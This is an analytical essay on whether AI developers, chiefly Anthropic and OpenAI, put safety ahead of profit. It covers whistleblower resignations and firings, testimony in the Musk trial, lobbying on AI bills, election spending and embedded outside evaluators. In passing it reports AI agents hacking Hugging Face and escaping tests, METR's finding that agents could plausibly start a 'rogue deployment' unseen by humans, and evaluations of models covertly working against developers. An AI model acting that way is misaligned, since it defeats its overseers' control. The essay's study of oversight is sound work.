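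Staff at AI companies have debated keeping the strongest models for internal use. A company that did this would give up sales and profit, but it could continue its capability progress by using the model to build a better one. The public might mistake this for a slowdown.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

People who resign usually give up more than people who sign a letter. Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and wanted much more of its effort to go into security, monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models. He knew first-hand about his team's requests for computing power, and several anonymous colleagues later supported his complaint about the 20% share that OpenAI had promised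 the team.

Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer reply for both of them, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AI's risks, called for international governance early and helped pioneer the testing of AI for catastrophic risks. All of that could be true even if Leike's team was short of chips. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, which gave him a commercial reason to think badly of OpenAI, but he had made his criticisms before he started there.

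Vox then reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed. This explained why so few former employees had criticised OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

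OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would not do so. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, though Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within days the company released most former employees from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms into some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

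The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost worthless as evidence that they were satisfied.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because most of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to silence criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts.

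Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the whistleblowers' letter gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's conduct. But people complaining that they can't disclose details will naturally disclose few, and the letter is much better evidence about the restrictions on what they can say.

### Resignations and firings since then

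Other researchers complained about limits on what they could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on AI's dangers was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who left that October after leading work on preparing for very capable AI, also said OpenAI had increasingly restricted his publications. He was not hostile to the company. Altman and others commented on drafts of his farewell essay, Fortune (2024) noted, and Brundage said AI companies in general don't necessarily give safety enough attention.

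Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". 10News reported that he had found it hard to ensure that the organisation's principles truly guided its actions. He was senior enough to have seen this happen, but without specific examples, outsiders can't tell whether he meant a dangerous decision or the ordinary compromises of a large company.

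The same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objection, which is consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face hack. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models' written reasoning readable, and Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on formal arguments that its models are safe. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI accusing them of a "breach of trust" and saying the firings "were not about safety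 concerns or speaking out".

The three denied breaking the rules. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that the policies for working with outside investigators were still being developed at the time. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because the IT department had failed to remove her access, and had reported it within minutes. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes Balesni as saying he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. (Koch and his two co-authors campaign for whistleblowers.)

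Neither side has published the documents that would settle this. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even by safety researchers, and OpenAI had already fired two researchers for alleged leaks in 2024. Whoever is right, remaining staff will probably talk to outsiders less if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues also wrote that until the firings, employees at OpenAI could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. That deserves some weight because they had good reason to criticise the company.

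### What protects whistleblowers now

The law has improved since 2024, but unevenly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 bans retaliation for safety warnings only if they concern a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

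Suppose an OpenAI engineer had warned the government in June 2026 that agents might escape from a test and hack another company. SB 53 might not have protected him, because he wasn't a safety specialist and the likely damage was well under $1 billion. He would have had stronger protection if he had reported that OpenAI skipped a test promised in its safety framework. SB 53 made skipping such a test illegal, and an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation.

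US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if no law has been broken. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill and extending them to contractors. Neither proposal had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The European Union opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and its whistleblower protections began to cover violations of its AI Act in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki.

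Companies could do more without waiting for legislators. In the summer of 2025, five of the six companies assessed in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* did not publish their whistleblowing policies. A company may have a good policy that it doesn't publish, but someone deciding whether to work there can't check it.

### Testimony in the Musk trial

A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Witnesses in the case had to answer questions under oath. OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them, and Musk's could produce documents written years before the dispute. But the judge did not want a debate about AI's dangers, so the evidence on safety came up mostly in arguments about Altman's honesty.

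Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified that he had wrongly said OpenAI's legal department saw no need for an internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo before its launch. She described a "culture of lying". Helen Toner, another former director, questioned Altman's honesty too. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the warning signs that led the board to act.

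This testimony partly explains the official summary of the 2023 dismissal, which attributed it to lost trust rather than concerns about product safety. If McCauley is right, the directors lost trust in Altman partly because he had misrepresented a safety procedure. They could have been worried about his honesty without thinking that GPT-4 Turbo itself was dangerous.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, complained in a 2022 memo that "our approach is do-everything and do it fast", according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*. In a later recorded deposition, she accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. The memo is probably better evidence than the deposition, because she wrote it before she left and founded Thinking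 Machines, which competes with OpenAI. But the memo is about chaotic management in general and doesn't identify a skipped safety test.

Musk's lawyers also called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra reported that she was one of three witnesses that day who suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

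OpenAI disputed both the testimony and Musk's motive for suing. It argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and its lawyers showed that he had explored merging OpenAI with Tesla. Altman testified that Musk had once wanted 90% of OpenAI, and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". McCauley's account could be true whatever Musk's motives, but his lawyers chose the witnesses and had little reason to look for employees who thought OpenAI's safety reviews worked well.

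### What surveys can add

Surveys can reach people who would never write an open letter, but few have asked AI researchers whether they trust AI companies. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, 17% of those invited. The researchers had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, and low trust in Facebook and Chinese companies. They trusted scientific and international organisations more. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of the current race, and many respondents were academics with no inside knowledge of the companies.

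Response rates are often even lower. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers, 6.2% of those invited, about whether AI could have experiences. Its invitations did not reveal the exact topic, which should have made people with strong views less likely to dominate. If a survey about trust had the same response rate and 60% of respondents said they distrusted AI companies, the true share among everyone invited could still be anywhere from 4% to 98%.

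Studies of staff are less precise so far. A report commissioned by the US government drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials and employees of leading AI companies. Its co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*), but such interviews can't show how common the concern is. Researchers at the University of Manchester concluded in 2026 that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture stops them from acting. They plan to test this in a larger survey.

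AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them and how their companies respond. But employees don't have to name their company, and AIWI won't compare companies, so the results won't show whether Anthropic's staff are less worried than Meta's.

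Companies could get better answers by asking all their staff a factual question, such as "Did you see anyone shorten a safety test to meet a deadline this year?" An outside researcher could protect them with a coin toss. Everyone tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin. If 600 of 1,000 employees say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 100 come from the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so about 20% saw a shortened test.

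### Who speaks and who stays

Public testimony can give a distorted picture even if everyone is honest, because worried employees are more likely to leave and more likely to talk. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom think its leaders neglect safety. Each year, 20% of the worried employees and 5% of the others leave. Of those who leave, 30% of the worried and 2% of the others speak publicly.

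| Group | Share who think leaders neglect safety |
|---|---|
| All employees at the start | 30% |
| People who leave in the first year | 63% |
| Leavers who speak publicly | 96% |
| Employees who remain after one year | 27% |
| Employees who remain after five years, without new hiring | 15% |

A journalist who interviewed the public critics would think nearly everyone was alarmed. After five years, the company could truthfully report that only 15% of its staff were alarmed, even though nobody had changed their mind and its leaders had not become more careful.

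Shares make it even harder to interpret what the remaining employees say. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a damaging revelation reduced the price by 10%. But an employee who has sold that much can afford to resign and speak freely, so a listing might lead to more criticism once staff can sell.

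Nearly all the testimony also concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 two former xAI employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety, and one called safety "a dead org" at xAI, but two anonymous accounts are very little evidence. Staff at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published nothing comparable to the letters from staff at American companies. They may be satisfied or have more to fear from speaking out.

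Researchers could use Anthropic's listing to test whether owning shares discourages insiders from speaking out. Employees of newly listed companies usually have to wait some months before they can sell their shares freely. Researchers could count safety-related resignations and public criticism from Anthropic insiders before and after this restriction ends, and compare the change with that at OpenAI, which is still private. If criticism rose sharply only at Anthropic, some of its employees had probably been keeping quiet to protect the value of their shares.

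## What companies ask governments to do

Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI say that competition stops any one company from slowing down. A law could slow all of them, so their employers' requests to legislators are a good test of this explanation. If hypothesis (b) is true, and leaders care about safety but competition limits them, they should want strict rules that bind everyone. If (c) is true, and companies act responsibly only where it pays, they should resist expensive rules or ask for ones that mainly burden their rivals.

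Asking for regulation doesn't show whether a company puts responsibility before profit. Suppose a safety law costs each company $20 million a year in staff and audits. That is 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, but about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A selfish market leader might support the law because it would hold back smaller competitors. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation in October 2025.

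Lawfare pointed out that Amodei repeatedly says regulation should exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. This would spare startups the cost of complying, but a rival just large enough for the law to cover would still be at a disadvantage.

A more revealing test is whether a rule would place a new burden on the company and whether anyone could enforce it over the company's objections.

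### Amodei's proposed law

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of what each would add to Anthropic's costs.

| Element | What developers would have to do | New cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the dangers of their models | Small, since it already publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Test for severe dangers and let outsiders check the work | Probably modest |
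| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access close to an employee's | Small, since it already does |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next | Large, since its own wait is 14 days |
| Pacing | Advance capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up | Possibly very large |

If Congress enacted only the first three, Anthropic's rivals would have to adopt practices that Anthropic already pays for. A sincere company and a selfish one would both welcome that. Anthropic's support for the speed limit and the pacing rule is better evidence of sincerity, because they would restrict Anthropic much more than it restricts itself. They could also hurt the leading company most, since a 90-day wait could use up much of its few months' lead over any rival whose weaker model didn't trigger the rule.

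However, a company risks little by proposing a law that nobody expects to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. We will learn more if a bill gets close to a vote and Anthropic's lobbyists have to choose which parts to fight for.

Amodei also took positions that could be expensive for Anthropic, because they would leave it exposed to laws from 50 state legislatures and to jury trials. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also said that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care.

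### The draft that Anthropic gave to Congress

Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic's representatives were circulating in Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The bill was considerably weaker than the essay's proposals.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency could suspend a model.

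The Hugging Face hack shows how hard this standard would be to meet. The hack did little economic damage, but Amodei wrote in September that a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. Under Anthropic's draft, officials who shared that worry would have had to convince a judge that the disaster was imminent before they could stop the next model.

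*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would let outside evaluators certify themselves and never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them, so a developer could hire the least demanding evaluator. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and automated AI research, but concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have won.

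A more sympathetic explanation for part of this is that Anthropic may have feared officials, though that doesn't explain why evaluators should be able to certify themselves. The Pentagon had punished Anthropic that year for refusing its terms, and a company in that position might want a judge between itself and an angry official even if it welcomed strict rules. Mowshowitz made the point more harshly, writing that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

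Anthropic first defended the draft as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Its head of federal affairs then said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that Amodei has since said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he hadn't read it and that his staff went beyond their task. That may be true, but a company's lobbyists influence laws whether or not its chief executive reads their drafts. The essay may show what he wanted all along, or the criticism may have changed Anthropic's position. The company's next draft should make it clearer which is true, especially in its provisions on who approves the evaluators and who can stop a model.

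### Three state bills

State legislatures have forced companies to take positions on specific legal text. California's SB 1047 (2024) was the hardest of the three main bills for them to accept. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. For a first violation that caused serious harm, the state could have fined them up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $100 million for a $1 billion training run. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

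OpenAI, Google and Meta all sent letters opposing SB 1047. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and that Congress should make the rules. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to rely more on penalties after a disaster than on enforcement beforehand. Legislators made some of these changes, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

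| Developer | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, enacted) | New York's RAISE Act (2025, enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed it | Supported the final version |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Supported the final version |
| Google | Opposed | No known public position | No known public position |
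| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | No known public position |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No known public position | No known public position |

The companies became more supportive as the bills demanded less. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version much closer to SB 53, with fines of up to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI supported this version.

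Companies can also oppose bills indirectly. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, lobbied against SB 53. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, advertised against the RAISE Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said in October 2025 that OpenAI had used its legal fight with Musk to demand Calvin's private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Calvin was also among the angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill a year later, so he is probably not a partisan of either company.

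Federal lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not which side it took. Meta reported spending about $26 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each, but Meta's total covers all its lobbying, from children's safety to tax. Researchers could learn more from the letters companies send to legislators. They could record every amendment a company requested and whether it would have increased or reduced that company's own duties, then compare the results with its public statements.

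### Where OpenAI, Google and Meta stand now

OpenAI's position has moved back and forth. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework with tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates frontier models. The center would also measure how far AI is improving itself.

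*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the framework, warned that the main requirements depend on steps the framework doesn't mention. This matters because a company can safely support a duty that won't apply until the government has built something else. OpenAI's later request that California strengthen SB 53 is more impressive because that law already binds the company. But OpenAI made the request after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, when it could expect tougher rules anyway.

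Google told the White House in March 2025 that federal law should override state rules on frontier models. It also argued that developers shouldn't be responsible for how customers misuse their models. That July it signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but complained that European rules might slow the technology down. Google seems willing to accept duties to test and document its models, but less willing than Amodei says he is to keep full liability for harm.

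Meta refused to sign the European code, and its head of global affairs said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Because Meta opposes the code openly, there is less of a gap between what it says and what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. The Chinese developers presumably also try to influence their government, but they publish no comparable letters, so outsiders can see almost none of this.

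### Money in the 2026 elections

Much of the political money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. In July, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate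 super PAC* that Amodei gave $1 million to a committee on that side.

Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may have little effect, because a gift that pays for other work lets a group spend more of its remaining money on elections.

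The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress in New York. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of election filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected regulation.

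The industry's money became less welcome after that. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

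Meta ran its own campaign in the states. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million to help state politicians friendly to the AI industry.

Spending millions to defeat the candidate who wrote a safety law fits hypothesis (c) rather well. But most of Leading the Future's known donors are investors, and Brockman gave as an individual, so the donations are weaker evidence about OpenAI than Meta's spending is about Meta. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which is a judgement about tactics, not the goal. Amodei's $1 million for the other side is about 0.005% of his nearly $20 billion stake in Anthropic, so it shows which side he supports but is hardly a sacrifice.

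### The White House Accord

President Trump has preferred agreements to laws. In May 2026 he put off signing an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. The draft proposed a 90-day review period. After industry pushback, he signed a version in June that cut it to 30 days, according to PPC Land. The review was also voluntary, Fortune noted.

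On 29 September, the five large American developers and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, audits by both company staff and outsiders, and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

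Companies as different as Meta and Anthropic signed the accord on the same day, so we can learn almost nothing from their signatures about which is more responsible. A refusal would have been more informative, but also unwise with the president hosting the event. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force, and the companies' responses to that could soon reveal more. A company that means to keep its promises has little reason to object, unless it distrusts the officials who would enforce them.

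### Does supporting regulation cost anything?

Anthropic has faced some political backlash for its positions. Weeks after it endorsed SB 53, Sacks publicly accused the company of making "woke AI". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that Amodei responded with a long statement saying the company's models were not politically biased and that it was committed to American leadership in AI. In February 2026, during the Pentagon dispute, Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

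In its S-1, Anthropic warns investors about political retaliation over its safety positions. According to Nolan, the filing says the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such warnings are weak evidence of what worries a company, because companies list every risk they can think of to avoid shareholder lawsuits. But this one describes something that had already happened, so Anthropic's leaders clearly know that angering the government can be expensive.

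The political cost of endorsing a bill could exceed the cost of complying with the law. If endorsing it raised the chance of losing $3 billion in government-related business by five percentage points, the expected loss would be $150 million, more than seven times the $20 million compliance cost in the earlier example. (The figures are invented.) A company that wanted only to burden small rivals would probably look for a cheaper way to do it.

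Asking for AI regulation is probably less politically risky than it was. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that their leaders want to pass a bill on AI. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, the president's party controlled Congress and his AI adviser was hostile to state regulation. SB 53 is a much weaker law than the one Amodei now proposes, but endorsing it was politically riskier than publishing an essay four weeks after the election.

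## Outside inspection and the studies still to be done

No American law yet requires developers to admit outside inspectors, but Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let some in. Inspectors working inside a company can read training records and question staff about events that outsiders otherwise hear of only through leaks or lawsuits. So far they have mostly measured how dangerous the models are, and have looked much less at what executives do when safety and revenue conflict.

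### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's terms were much tighter six weeks earlier. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for an evaluation, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

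Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisors away. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop a release, and nobody should call it a regulator. METR can still tell the public things Anthropic would rather not publish, and throwing it out for doing so would attract a lot of attention.

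Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. One is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

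OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information in their reports and ask them to delay publication. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of that promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not "employee-like". Apollo Research's pilot, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), is the longest of those with a published length, at four months.

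| Evaluator | Team or period | Subject | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | No veto, narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can rely on it in print |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
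| METR at OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The condition on Apollo matters most for judging OpenAI's priorities. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager shortened a test to meet a launch date. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken, but it gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that would embarrass it. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

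Transluce can expose obstruction in similar ways. It will report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and it will give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee could therefore learn about problems in an internal model that the public won't hear about.

Google and Meta have accepted a lighter kind of inspection. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, as did Anthropic and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" that would run without any human knowing. Each company approved which of its private information METR could disclose for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

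### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed inspection so far covers the speed of Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explained that the METR staff together did the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

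Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence alone suggests 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

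Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Both points may be true. METR began this work two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, and Anthropic could redact anything not already public. The next reports should show whether "narrow" redactions leave readers with more of the evidence.

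METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and found that the public one understated the speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In public, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

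The public sentence was probably not false, since 1.97 is less than two. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic felt, and a reader deciding whether to worry would have wanted to know both. An earlier review, METR (2026), similarly found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere.

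METR twice agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low, but both times thought flaws in the public case for this made it too reassuring. Two honest mistakes would both lean towards reassurance by chance a quarter of the time, so this justifies little more than reading Anthropic's next report carefully. Anthropic also gave METR the private wording that made the criticism possible. No other developer is known to have allowed a published comparison of this kind, so nobody can say whether Anthropic is less candid than OpenAI or Google, or just more open to checking.

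The inspection may have had some effect. METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, and five days later Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic may have already planned to tell them, and dated drafts of the filing would show whether it had.

### What inspectors still can't see

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capability and safety research. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may be innocent, such as lack of time, but this part of the inspection would have revealed the most about Anthropic's priorities. The 6% that Anthropic has published for one week in July remains self-reported.

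METR also worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa notes that it didn't ask to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

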